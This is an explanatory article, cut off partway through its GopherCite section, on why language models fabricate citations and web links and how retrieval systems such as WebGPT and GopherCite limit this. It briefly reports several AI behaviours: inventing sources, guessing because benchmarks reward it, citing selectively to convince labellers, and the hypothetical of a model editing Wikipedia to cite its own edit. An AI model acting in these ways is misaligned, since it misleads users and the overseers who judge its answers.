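# Retrieval-augmented generation and fabricated sources: when retrieval prevents invented links and when models still write them from memory

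## What is a fabricated source, and what is retrieval meant to change?

A fabricated source is a reference to a document that never existed. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce them when a user asks for evidence. Examples include an article with a believable title and author, a court decision that no court issued, and a web address that never led to a page. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a court sanctioned a New York attorney for filing a brief with case citations that ChatGPT had invented.

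Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the usual remedy. Software fetches documents relevant to the question and gives them to the model before it answers, in the expectation that the model will cite them. This reduces fabrication but does not eliminate it. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that newer models fabricate citations less often than older ones but still do it, and Rao and colleagues estimate that 3 to 13% of the links in the output of ten systems that search had never led anywhere.

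### How a language model writes

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again. For a question $x$ and an answer $y$ made of $N$ tokens, the probability of the whole answer is the product of the steps:

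$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}p_\theta(y_i\mid x,\,y_{1:i-1})$$

Here $y_i$ is the token at position $i$, $y_{1:i-1}$ are the tokens before it, and $\theta$ is the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while the model answers. A model's parametric memory is what it can reproduce from its weights without looking anything up.

When a model writes a web address from memory, it generates the address a few characters at a time from its weights, without consulting the web. It tends to get common sequences right because they appeared many times in the training text, but for rare ones it produces whatever the weights happen to make probable. The word "memory" is therefore slightly misleading, since the weights contain no searchable list of documents and no record of which pages are real.

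### What a web address consists of

*Uniform Resource Identifier (URI)* (Berners-Lee, Fielding and Masinter, 2005) is the internet standard for web addresses, or URLs. It divides an address into a scheme (usually "https"), an authority (in practice the domain name), a path (on a museum's site, perhaps `/collections/coins/4417`), and optionally a query and a fragment. The last piece of the path is often an identifier, a number or short title that picks out one item on the site.

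These parts run from most to least significant, left to right, and the standard lets the domain holder name everything after the domain. Only the museum decides whether coin 4417 has a page. But anyone who has seen a few of its addresses can write `/collections/coins/4418`, and that address will be well formed whether or not the page exists, because URL syntax rules cover only the characters in an address. Berners-Lee and colleagues warn that when somebody writes down an address, "access to the resource is neither guaranteed nor implied."

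The standard also doesn't require an address to keep leading to the same content. Web pages often move or disappear. Rao and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center figure that a quarter of the web pages from 2013 to 2023 have disappeared.

A non-resolving link is an address that returns an error or no answer when tested. It may be a dead link, which once led to a page, or a fabricated link, which never did. The two look the same in a browser, so Rao and colleagues distinguish them using the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. If the archive holds a snapshot from any date, they call the link "stale" (dead). If it holds none, they call the link "hallucinated" (fabricated). The archive has gaps, so a missing snapshot is good evidence of fabrication but not proof.

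### Retrieval-augmented generation

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the technique under its current name. The system combines a retriever, which finds text, with a generator, which writes the output.

The retriever searched a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018, cut into 21 million passages of about 100 words. One neural network turned each passage $z$ into a list of numbers, $\mathbf{d}(z)$, and another turned the question into a list of the same length, $\mathbf{q}(x)$. The software then looked for the passages whose lists had the largest dot product with the question's (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results). It kept the top $k$ of them, five or ten during training, and the dot products also determined how much each passage counted:

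$$p_\eta(z\mid x)\propto\exp\!\left(\mathbf{d}(z)^{\top}\mathbf{q}(x)\right)$$

where $\eta$ stands for the retriever's own parameters.

The generator was BART, a language model with 400 million parameters. It read the question and one passage, simply joined end to end, and assigned probabilities to possible answers. The probability of an answer in the complete system is a sum over the retrieved passages:

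$$p(y\mid x)\;\approx\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{top-}k}p_\eta(z\mid x)\,\prod_{i=1}^{N}p_\theta(y_i\mid x,\,z,\,y_{1:i-1})$$

The factor $p_\eta(z\mid x)$ is the weight of passage $z$ for this question. The factor $p_\theta(y_i\mid x,z,y_{1:i-1})$ is the probability that the generator gives to the next token after reading the question, the passage and its own answer so far. Multiplying these token probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer on the strength of one passage, and the sum then averages over passages according to their weights. (The sign is $\approx$ because the sum leaves out the millions of passages below the top $k$.)

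For example, suppose the retriever returns two passages with weights 0.7 and 0.3, and the answer is a single token. If the generator gives that token a probability of 0.9 with the first passage in its input and 0.2 with the second, its overall probability is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

Lewis and colleagues called this version RAG-Sequence, since one passage at a time accounts for the whole answer. In a variant, RAG-Token, they moved the sum inside the product, so that each token can draw on a different passage:

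$$p(y\mid x)\;\approx\;\prod_{i=1}^{N}\;\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{top-}k}p_\eta(z\mid x)\,p_\theta(y_i\mid x,\,z,\,y_{1:i-1})$$

For an answer one token long the two versions agree.

The retrieved documents strongly influence the answer. To test this, the researchers listed 82 world leadership posts that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. They asked the system who held each post, using the same model weights with a Wikipedia index from each date. With the index from the matching year, it correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders. With the other year's index, the figures fell to 12% and 4%. Evaluators also compared 452 pairs of quiz questions, and judged the RAG version more factual in 42.7% of cases and the version by BART alone more factual in 7.1%.

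Current systems mostly do something simpler. In the standard pipeline that Sunil, V and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation*, describe, the software joins all the retrieved passages to the question and runs the model on the combined text. The sum over passages drops out, and the model conditions on the whole bundle $D$ at once:

$$p_\theta(y\mid x,D)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}p_\theta(y_i\mid x,\,D,\,y_{1:i-1})$$

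In many products the bundle comes from a live web search instead of a stored index. A search-augmented model like this triggers the search by writing a request to a tool, but it may not write one. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on the same 1,000 prompts and found that GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. Without a search, $D$ is empty and the formula reduces to the one for a model writing from memory.

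### The weights take part in every token

In all of these formulas, the retrieved text is a condition, written to the right of the bar. It raises the probability of some tokens and lowers that of others, but rules none out. The generator's weights $\theta$ also appear in every factor, so the generator can still produce a token that appears in none of the retrieved passages.

Lewis and colleagues observed their system using both kinds of memory, the retrieved passages and the model's weights, within one sentence. The system wrote a clue in the style of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* for the answer "Hemingway", and they tracked how much each token depended on each of five retrieved passages. A passage that mentioned *The Sun Also Rises* dominated at the token "Sun". No passage stood out for the rest of the title, which suggested that the generator could complete it from its weights. To test this,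 they gave the opening words "The Sun" to a BART model with no retrieval, and it completed the title correctly.

Similarly, on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. A system that can only copy text from its documents would have scored zero on those questions.

For answers, that 11.8% is a bonus. For links it is the source of the trouble. An address travels from a fetched document into the answer only if the model copies it token by token, and the formula makes such copying likely at best. A model that can finish a famous book title from its weights can finish a museum's web address from them too, and the arithmetic is the same whether or not the finished address leads to a page. (None of the tasks in the 2020 experiments asked for a link, so the question did not arise there.)

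Any guarantee therefore has to come from the software around the model. Rao and colleagues write that retrieval rules out fabricated links by design when it draws on a known corpus, a fixed collection of documents with identifiers that software can check. They add that commercial products may still produce links from parametric memory, which is what the model learned in training. OpenAI's WebGPT and DeepMind's GopherCite, two early systems, prevented fabricated links by letting the model cite only what the software had fetched.

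### Retrieved or not, real or not

The retrieved set is the documents and addresses that the software received while answering one question. A link from memory is one that the model writes from its weights instead. Whether a link was retrieved or written from memory does not determine whether its page exists. All four combinations occur, as these invented examples show.

| | The page exists | There is no page |
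|---|---|---|
| **The link is in the retrieved set** | A search returns a museum's page on a hoard of Roman coins, and the answer links to it. | A search index still lists a town's flood plan of 2016, but the town deleted the page last spring. The answer passes on a dead link. |
| **The link is from memory** | The model runs no search and writes the address of an encyclopedia article on Roman coinage. The article is there. | The model writes the museum's domain followed by `/research/coin-hoards-2021`. The museum never made such a page, so the link is fabricated. |

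Conversations with chatbots include many working links that were not retrieved, as well as some retrieved links that are dead. Amani and colleagues collected conversations that 613 people had donated from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, along with the search results behind each answer. In the ChatGPT data, 8,930 cited links did not appear among the search results, and 7,930 of those (89%) led to a working page. Most of the links from memory went to Wikipedia, which probably explains much of this high rate, because Wikipedia's addresses are short, regular and common in training text. Of the 159,580 links that came from search results, 2,566 were dead.

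When the researchers applied the archive test of Rao and colleagues to the same data, it marked 3,190 of ChatGPT's retrieved links as "hallucinated", although a search engine had returned them. Some may be pages that vanished before the archive took a snapshot, and others may be faulty addresses in the search index, but the model did not make them up. The label means that a link fails today and has no archived copy. To find out whether the model invented it, one needs the record of what the search returned.

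A model can write a working link from memory to a page that was not retrieved. In that case, it did not have the page's text while writing the answer, so anything the answer attributes to that page came from memory or from another page.

### Five questions to ask of a citation

It helps to take the possible faults of a citation in a fixed order:

1. Does the source exist?
2. Did the software retrieve it for this answer?
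3. Does it support the claim?
4. Did the answer come from it?
5. Is the claim true?

A cited page has to exist before anyone can check whether it supports a claim. Rao and colleagues call existence "logically prior" and point out that evaluations overestimate how reliable citations are when they measure support but assume the page exists.

Whether the software retrieved the source is in principle the easiest thing to establish. Anyone with the retrieval log can compare the link against it, ignoring differences in spelling that don't matter, such as capital letters in a domain name. But the operator holds the log, and a reader who sees only the finished answer usually cannot tell a retrieved link from a working one that the model wrote from memory.

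Support means that the cited page backs the claim attached to it, and somebody has to read the page to judge this. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tests citations in a similar order of difficulty: whether the link opens, whether the page is on the topic, and whether it supports the specific facts. For the leading commercial models tested, more than 94% of links opened, but only 39 to 77% of citations passed the check on facts.

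It is harder to determine where an answer came from. A model can produce a claim from memory and then cite a page that happens to agree with it, which is called a post-rationalised citation. The page exists and supports the claim, and the software may well have retrieved it, but the model didn't use it to produce the answer. Amani and colleagues partly address this problem by splitting answers into single claims and looking for text that supports each one, first in the cited pages and then in the search results that the answer didn't cite. A match shows that the claim could have come from that page, but not that the model used it.

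Truth comes last because it depends on more than the citation. A page can support a claim and be wrong, and a claim can be right even if its source is fictitious. In *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written investment research, one report put the price of the software company Synopsys's acquisition of Ansys at $35 billion. Other sources confirm that price, but the cited page could not be found, and the Wayback Machine had no record of it. Another report cited a real, relevant page for a false claim. It stated that the British competition authority had closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024 and linked to the authority's own page on the case, but the timetable on that page gives the closing date as 3 November.

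## Why do models invent links when they write from memory?

Some parts of a web address follow a pattern, and others are arbitrary. A model can write the patterned parts even if the address never appeared in its training text. It can get the arbitrary parts right only if it has memorized the address, which usually requires the address to appear more than once in that text. Otherwise, it writes something plausible in their place.

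*GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same process for academic references. A model strings together tokens that are common in a field, such as the surname "Vaswani" and the conference name "NeurIPS", and the rigid format of a reference makes the result look authentic.

### Predictable and arbitrary parts of an address

Almost all of a Wikipedia address follows a pattern, so anyone who knows an article's title can write its address by replacing the spaces with underscores. The English article on jellyfish has the path `/wiki/Jellyfish`, and the article on collective nouns has `/wiki/Collective_noun`.

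Now suppose that a newspaper publishes an article at `/world/europe-48213097`, where the last eight digits are a number from the publisher's database. The domain, the section and the hyphen are all predictable, and so is the fact that eight digits follow. The digits themselves are not. There are $10^8$, or 100 million, ways to fill the eight places, and neither the headline nor the subject of the article favours one over another. A model that has not memorised this number has one chance in 100 million of writing it. If the newspaper has published 500,000 articles, a random number will lead to some article about once in 200 attempts, and that article will almost certainly be about something else. (If the site numbers its articles in order of publication, the date narrows the range, but a model would have to have learnt the sequence to benefit.)

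Partial memory doesn't help much either, because the probability of getting the whole number right is the product of the probabilities for each digit. Suppose for simplicity that each digit is one token and that the model gives the correct digit a probability of 0.95 every time. The probability of getting all eight right is $0.95^8\approx0.66$, so about a third of attempts produce a wrong address. One wrong digit makes it a different address, whereas a sentence with a slightly wrong word is usually still usable.

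Many sites fall between these two cases. A blog may build the path from the headline but drop the short words, or keep the wording of an earlier headline. A model can then write an address that is very close to the real one but doesn't work.

### Writing Wikipedia addresses from memory

If this account is right, models should be good at writing Wikipedia addresses, and they are. In *Large Language Models are Built-in Autoregressive Search Engines*, Ziems, Yu and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's GPT-3 as a search engine with no index. They gave it a question, asked which Wikipedia URLs would have the answer, and ended the prompt with the start of a Wikipedia address for the model to complete. Software then extracted the addresses, requested each page, and discarded any address that failed.

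On WebQ, a set of questions for testing search systems, the model's first address led to a page containing an accepted answer for 76.8% of the questions, compared with 61.1% for a search through Google's programming interface restricted to Wikipedia. With ten worked examples in the prompt and ten addresses per question, at least one of the pages held an answer for 89.9% of the questions. The share of addresses that were valid was lower, and it fell as the researchers asked for more of them, though it stayed above 68%. They note that only six or seven of ten addresses may lead to a real page. These errors occurred even though the site's addresses are highly predictable.

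In one of their examples, GPT-3 wrote ten addresses for the question of which sea creatures form a "smack" (the answer is jellyfish). Nine belonged to real articles, most of them on jellyfish and their relatives. The tenth, `/wiki/Smack_(group)`, did not exist, but it followed Wikipedia's convention of adding a word in brackets when a title has several meanings, as in the real article "Smack (ship)".

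A predictable address also helps little when the model's weights barely cover the topic. Ziems and colleagues divided their questions by whether the answer was among the million most common entities on Wikipedia, and the method found the right page many times more often when it was. The address format itself also helped, since the first result was right considerably less often when the researchers asked for article titles instead.

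*Attributed Question Answering* (Bohnet, Tran and colleagues, 2022) compared citing from memory with retrieval. Each system had to give a short answer and a Wikipedia paragraph that supported it, and five trained raters judged whether the paragraph fully backed the answer. One system retrieved passages before writing the answer. Another used PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model, which the researchers had trained further to write an answer and a Wikipedia URL without retrieval. Software then picked the best-matching paragraph on that page.

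The retrieval system cited a page that supported its answer for 65.5% of 1,000 questions, and PaLM did so for 46.0%. Yet PaLM's answers matched the reference answer more often (50.1% versus 41.1%). PaLM was better at producing the answer than at producing a page that supported it. A failure did not always mean an invented URL, since the page could be real but irrelevant, or the software could have picked the wrong paragraph from the right page. The researchers do not report what share of the URLs did not exist.

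### Facts that appear once in the training text

These experiments do not show whether better training would remove the errors. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, showed that for some kinds of fact it would not, even if the training text contained no mistakes.

The argument depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. In this argument, a language model is calibrated if the statements it gives a certain probability appear about that often in real text. Pretraining, the first stage of training, pushes a model toward calibration because it rewards the model for matching the probabilities of its training text.

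Now take facts that are arbitrary, in that no rule lets you work out one from the others. Their example is who ate what for lunch, where, when and why. Suppose a training set has 1,000 documents with one such fact in each, and 200 of these facts appear in only one document. How often would a new document contain a fact that none of the 1,000 contained? A classical result, the Good-Turing estimate, puts this at the share of facts seen exactly once, here 20%. (If many of the facts you have collected are one-offs, there are probably many more that you haven't met yet.)

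A calibrated model must therefore assign roughly 20% of its probability to statements that were not in its training set. Nothing in the training set distinguishes the true statements in this group from the false ones, and the false ones are far more numerous. For example, a person could plausibly have eaten any of many lunches last Tuesday, but she ate only one. Nearly all of the 20% therefore goes to false statements.

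Kalai and Vempala turn this into a lower bound. For $n$ training documents, with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{hallucination rate}\;\ge\;\widehat{MF}-\text{miscalibration}-\frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|}-\frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\widehat{MF}$ is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by $n$. The second term measures how far the model is from perfect calibration. The third is tiny when plausible falsehoods greatly outnumber facts, and the last shrinks as the training set grows. With a million documents, $\widehat{MF}=0.20$, a miscalibration of 0.02 and ten million possible falsehoods for every fact, the bound is 0.20 − 0.02 − 0.00003 − 0.007, or about 17%.

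The proof assumes that each document contains at most one such fact, that the training text is entirely true, that falsehoods far outnumber facts, and that no unseen statement is much more likely to be true than the others. It also assumes that the facts don't change and that the model writes without a prompt. The first two assumptions mostly keep the mathematics simple, and errors in the training text would tend to make the problem worse. The assumption that unseen statements are about equally likely matters more, because it fails wherever there is a pattern to learn. It holds almost perfectly for an eight-digit article number with no pattern, but not for a Wikipedia address, which follows from the article's title.

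Academic articles hardly ever appear only once in training data. Even a paper that nobody cites is listed on its authors' CVs, on university pages and in several indexes. Kalai and Vempala therefore conclude from the bound that there is no statistical need for a model to invent the titles of publications. They suggest that when models do invent titles, the cause may be something else, such as the limited capacity of a model that has to store many other kinds of information. Models are probably more likely to invent web addresses than titles, because people usually refer to a paper by its title and authors, and to a local news story by what happened, so the exact address appears in fewer places than the work itself.

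Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". They start from a simpler task, deciding whether a given statement is valid. The test set is half valid statements and half random errors, and a language model can serve as the judge: it counts a statement as valid if it gives it a probability above a certain threshold. In the version without prompts, the model's rate of errors when writing then satisfies

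$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|}-\delta$$

where $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is its error rate as a judge ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), $|\mathcal V|$ and $|\mathcal E|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration. For facts that nobody could learn from the training text, the judge does little better than a coin toss. Its error rate approaches one half, and the error rate in writing can approach 100%.

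For arbitrary facts with one correct answer to each question, they again get a bound from facts seen once. With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err}\;\ge\;\frac{S}{N}-\frac{2}{W}-\delta-\frac{6\ln N+35}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples, $S$ is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, and $W$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any of the questions. A birthday has 364 wrong answers and an eight-digit article number has 99,999,999, so the second term is almost zero for article numbers. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% wrong. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can come close to this rate, so the bound cannot be made much stricter. They note that large models seldom err on facts that appear often, such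 as Einstein's birthday or the title of his dissertation.

### Why further training does not remove the guesses

None of this makes invention inevitable, despite the title of the 2023 paper. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and replies "I don't know" to all others never invents anything. The bound does not apply to it because it isn't calibrated. After pretraining, developers train a model to respond to users, and they could use this stage to teach it to abstain. GPT-4's answers to multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before this stage and less so after it, so developers do give up some calibration in practice.

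Kalai and colleagues attribute the remaining guesses to how tests are scored. Most benchmarks, the tests developers use to compare models, give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right therefore earns $p$ points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Even an article number with a one-in-100-million chance of being right raises the expected score, so a model that never guesses will rank below an otherwise identical model that always does. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

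Their proposal is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and to deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. The expected score of a guess becomes

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points, and a guess with even odds loses four points on average.

It is less clear how much of this applies to links. Most of the ten benchmarks consist of multiple-choice, mathematics or programming questions. Training for such questions encourages models to always give an answer. The argument holds only if this tendency persists when a user asks for a source, which seems plausible. Measuring the effect would require training the same model under each scoring rule and counting the invented references.

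### Asking about the same reference several times

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Each answer looks confident by itself, and only comparing them shows that the model was not recalling a particular date.

Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, used this principle to test for invented references. They asked each of six models for five existing works on each of 200 computer science topics, which gave 1,000 titles per model. A title counted as invented if a Bing search for it in quotation marks found nothing. To check the method, four computer scientists labelled 100 of the titles by hand, and each person's labels matched the Bing results on at least 99.

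The researchers then questioned the same model about the titles it had produced, without using any outside source. They asked directly whether each work existed, ten times in each of three wordings. They also asked indirectly, by having the model name the work's authors in three separate sessions and then estimate how much the lists overlapped. They borrowed this idea from police interviews, in which detectives question witnesses separately and ask for descriptions instead of a yes or no. The model repeatedly said that one title, a survey of communication complexity, existed, but it named three authors in one session and two others in another.

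The models tended to name the same authors from one session to the next for real works, but often named different ones for invented works. The researchers scored each test by the probability that a randomly chosen real title scores higher than a randomly chosen invented one, where 0.5 is chance. With GPT-4, the question about authors reached 0.878 and the plainest direct question 0.887. With ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, the question about authors did better than any direct question. Combining both kinds of question worked best for every model, though the tests were of little use for the smallest model.

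The test's failures often come from a pattern. GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*, and in all three sessions it named the same two authors, Hillier and Lieberman, who did write a book called *Introduction to Operations Research*. The model could predict these names from the title, much as it can predict a Wikipedia article's address from its title, so its answers agreed even though the book does not exist. The test also wrongly marks a real paper as invented when the model's weights don't contain its authors.

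Even so, the model's probabilities contain some information about whether a reference is real. Most of the probability falls on one list of authors when the reference is real, but it is spread over many lists when the reference is invented. The user can't see this difference, because the software shows only one sample, which looks the same in both cases. Agrawal and colleagues infer that invention is partly a problem of how software draws an answer from the model, and not entirely one of training. The information in the probabilities is incomplete, as the scores below 0.9 show.

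An article number should behave the same way. If the weights contain the number, repeated requests should mostly produce it. Otherwise, the digits should change from one attempt to the next.

### Fabrication rates without retrieval

Walters and Wilder reported in 2023 that GPT-3.5 had fabricated 55% of its citations and GPT-4 18%. In the experiment by Agrawal and colleagues, which dates from the same year, the rates for the 1,000 titles were higher:

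| Model | Invented titles |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 46.8% |
| ChatGPT | 59.6% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 66.2% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 68.3% |
| GPT-3 | 73.6% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 76.7% |

In both studies, newer OpenAI models invented sources less often than older ones. But GPT-4's rate was 18% in one study and 47% in the other, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing the task. Agrawal and colleagues asked for five works on each of 200 topics, some of them narrow, and a model that runs out of well-known titles before it reaches five has to fill the rest of the list with something else.

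In a more recent study, the largest of these, Xu and colleagues had 13 models generate 375,440 citations across 40 fields of computer science. The share of invalid citations ranged from 14.23% for the best model to 94.93% for the worst. To check a citation, their software searched for its title in DBLP (a bibliography of computer science), then in Google Scholar and then on the open web. It accepted the citation if the closest title was more than 90% similar, which allows for a difference of a word or two in a long title. About half of the generated citations (50.3%) failed this check, compared with only 0.4% of citations taken from real papers, so the method rarely mistakes a real work for an invented one. However, it checks only the title, so a real title with invented authors and the wrong year counts as valid. The share of citations with some error must therefore be higher than these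 figures.

These rates are for models that cannot look anything up, as is the case for a chatbot with search switched off. They do not carry over to published papers, whose authors have had a chance to check their citations. Xu and colleagues confirmed 739 invalid citations among 2.2 million in 56,381 papers from eight machine learning and computer security conferences, published from 2020 to 2025. About 1% of the papers contained at least one, and the share rose from an average of 0.89% in the years before 2025 to 1.61% that year. Xu and colleagues warn that future models may learn invented references from such papers and repeat them. If several papers copied the same invented reference, it would then appear more than once in the training text, and the assumption that this text is free of errors would no longer hold.

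The references that models get right are mostly to famous works. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025), a study of bias in how models select references, summarises experiments by Algaba and colleagues (2025) in which language models that generated reference lists strongly favoured highly cited works, along with recent papers, short titles and prestigious journals. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) examined citations from ten models. Among the citations that turned out to be real, the median work had been cited between 359 and 1,132 times, depending on the model, while the medians for the four fields in question lie between 50 and 100. Between 77 and 92% of the real citations were to works that anyone can read for free, compared with roughly half of the published literature.

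Models would show this pattern if they reliably reproduced only what appears many times in their training text. A famous paper appears in thousands of reference lists, and a free one is more likely to be in the training text in full. But part of the effect may come from selection, because these medians cover only real citations. If a model tries to cite an obscure paper and gets it wrong, the attempt counts as a fabrication and is excluded, so famous works are over-represented. The differences between models suggest that the choice of works also matters. The two with the highest fabrication rates, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.5, also had the lowest medians, so even their real citations were to less famous papers.

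## How did WebGPT and GopherCite keep invented sources out?

In WebGPT, the model picks a passage from a page that the software has just fetched, and the software writes the reference. In GopherCite, the model writes the reference itself, but the software blocks any title or quotation that does not occur in the fetched documents. Both methods prevent the model from citing a plausible but invented source.

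### WebGPT's browser

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) connected OpenAI's GPT-3 to a text-only web browser. Most of their questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

At each step, the software gives the model a written summary that contains the question, part of the current page and a record of past actions. The model replies with one command. The software carries it out and writes a new summary, which is the only information the model receives at the next step.

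| Command | What the software does |
|---|---|
| Search, with a query | Sends the query to Bing and shows a page of results |
| Clicked on link, with a number | Opens the link that has this number on the current page |
| Find in page, with some text | Moves to the next place where the text occurs |
| Scrolled down, Scrolled up, Top | Moves through the page |
| Back | Returns to the previous page |
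| Quote, with some text | Looks for the text on the current page and, if it is there, adds it to the references |
| End: Answer | Stops browsing and moves on to the answer |
| End: Nonsense, End: Controversial | Stops browsing without an answer |

If the model writes anything else, the software ignores it but counts it as an action. In the evaluations, the model had at most 100 actions per question.

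Suppose WebGPT needs to cite a newspaper article whose address ends in eight arbitrary digits. It first writes a free-text search query. A bad query brings up useless pages, but they still come from Bing's index. The software turns the results into plain text and shows each link as a number, followed by the link's wording and the domain it leads to. If the article is link 4, the model writes "Clicked on link 4", and the software, which already has the full address, fetches the page.

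It then strips the page down to its main text. If the page fails to load, the model gets an error message instead, so a dead link in the search index leaves it with no article to quote.

Next, the model writes "Quote" and a passage, or just the beginning and end of a long passage to save tokens. The software searches for this text on the current page, ignoring capitalization and spacing. If it finds a match, it stores the page's title, the domain name and the extract. Otherwise it stores nothing, so a copying mistake leads to a missing reference rather than the false one that a mistake in an address written from memory would produce.

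Browsing ends when the model gives the command to stop, runs out of actions or reaches a limit on the total length of its references. If it has collected at least one reference, a separate answering phase begins. The software gives the model the question and the numbered extracts, each under its title and domain. The model then writes an answer, citing the extracts by number in brackets after its statements.

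The model writes queries, link numbers, passages to look up and finally an answer with reference numbers, so it never has to write a web address.

Nakano and colleagues published WebGPT's answer to a randomly chosen question about why people decided that certain words are "bad". WebGPT had collected three extracts from one Vermont Public Radio page, one from a University of Virginia news site and one from the language-learning company Babbel. The answer cites only two of these five extracts, both from the radio page, so the reference list looks broader than it is. One of the answer's statements, that each word has its own history and means different things in different cultures and families, closely follows the extract it cites.

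The WebGPT researchers also considered whether a model that could fill in web forms might fabricate a source indirectly, by editing Wikipedia and then citing its own edit. They thought reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, would probably reinforce this if the model ever happened to do it. WebGPT's browser could only send queries to Bing and follow existing links, so the model could not make such edits.

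### Training and results

GPT-3 could not use the browser's commands without training. Nakano and colleagues therefore had freelance contractors answer questions in a graphical version of the browser, and trained the model to imitate these 6,209 demonstrations. Contractors also compared 21,548 pairs of answers, in which each answer had its own references, and chose the better one. A demonstration took about 15 minutes and a comparison about 10, or roughly 5,000 hours in total.

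The researchers used about 16,000 of the comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that reads a question and an answer with its references and returns a score. The difference between two scores predicts how often people prefer answer $A$ to answer $B$:

$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores. A lead of one point corresponds to a preference of about 73%.

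The best system generated 64 answers to each question with the 175-billion-parameter model and kept the one that the reward model scored highest, a method called best-of-64. People preferred its answers to those of the same model without this selection 68% of the time. Many attempts probably help because one may open a useless page while another finds a good one, and the reward model can score the answers afterwards.

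People preferred the best-of-64 system's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time, with ties counted as half a win. For the Reddit comparison, the researchers removed all references from WebGPT's answers and hired new contractors, so that citations would not reveal which answers were WebGPT's. Both results measure overall preference. Neither figure counts invented references, which the browser had no way to record.

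### Errors that a real reference does not prevent

WebGPT could still misreport a page it had quoted correctly. Nakano and colleagues write that its false statements were typically mistakes in paraphrasing or combining sources, not wild inventions. They did not measure how often this happened, because the contractors who compared answers found subtle errors hard to spot.

Training discouraged unsupported statements only indirectly. The labellers had a tool for marking how well the references supported each claim in an answer, but they did not research the facts. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. The labellers were supposed to give unsupported information the most weight in their final verdict, but a helpful and fluent answer could still make up for an unsupported sentence. The reward model was trained only on that verdict. Two labellers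 agreed 73% of the time.

Judging answers by their references also encourages models to choose references selectively. Nakano and colleagues warn that their procedure rewards references that labellers find convincing, even if those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole. If nine pages contradict a claim and one supports it, a model can quote only the supporting page, and a labeller who reads only the extracts has no reason to object.

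WebGPT usually accepted the assumptions in loaded questions. Its developers tested this by writing a sceptical, a neutral and an affirming question about each of 20 conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. For example, the neutral question about cutting a worm in half was whether it results in two worms, and the affirming one was how many worms someone can make from one. Affirming questions seemed to draw inaccurate answers more often, though the sample was too small to be sure. The wording had no clear effect on whether the answer endorsed the misconception, and the models rejected the misconceptions more often than they endorsed them.

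The quoted page can also be unreliable. In an example the researchers chose to show a failure, WebGPT was asked whether someone who dreams of doing something and makes a wish will succeed, and it answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true. The researchers add that citations make answers look more authoritative, so users may rely on those answers too much.

### GopherCite's constrained quotations

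GopherCite has no browser. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) sent each question unchanged to Google Search and put text from the resulting pages into the input of Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model. The model then wrote a single string containing a claim in angle brackets, a document's title in round brackets and a quotation from that document in square brackets, separated by percent signs.

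After brief training on good examples, the largest model quoted its source verbatim about 75% of the time without any constraint. For quotations of 40 tokens, even an accuracy of about 99.3% per token leaves about one in four with an error ($0.9928^{40}\approx0.75$).

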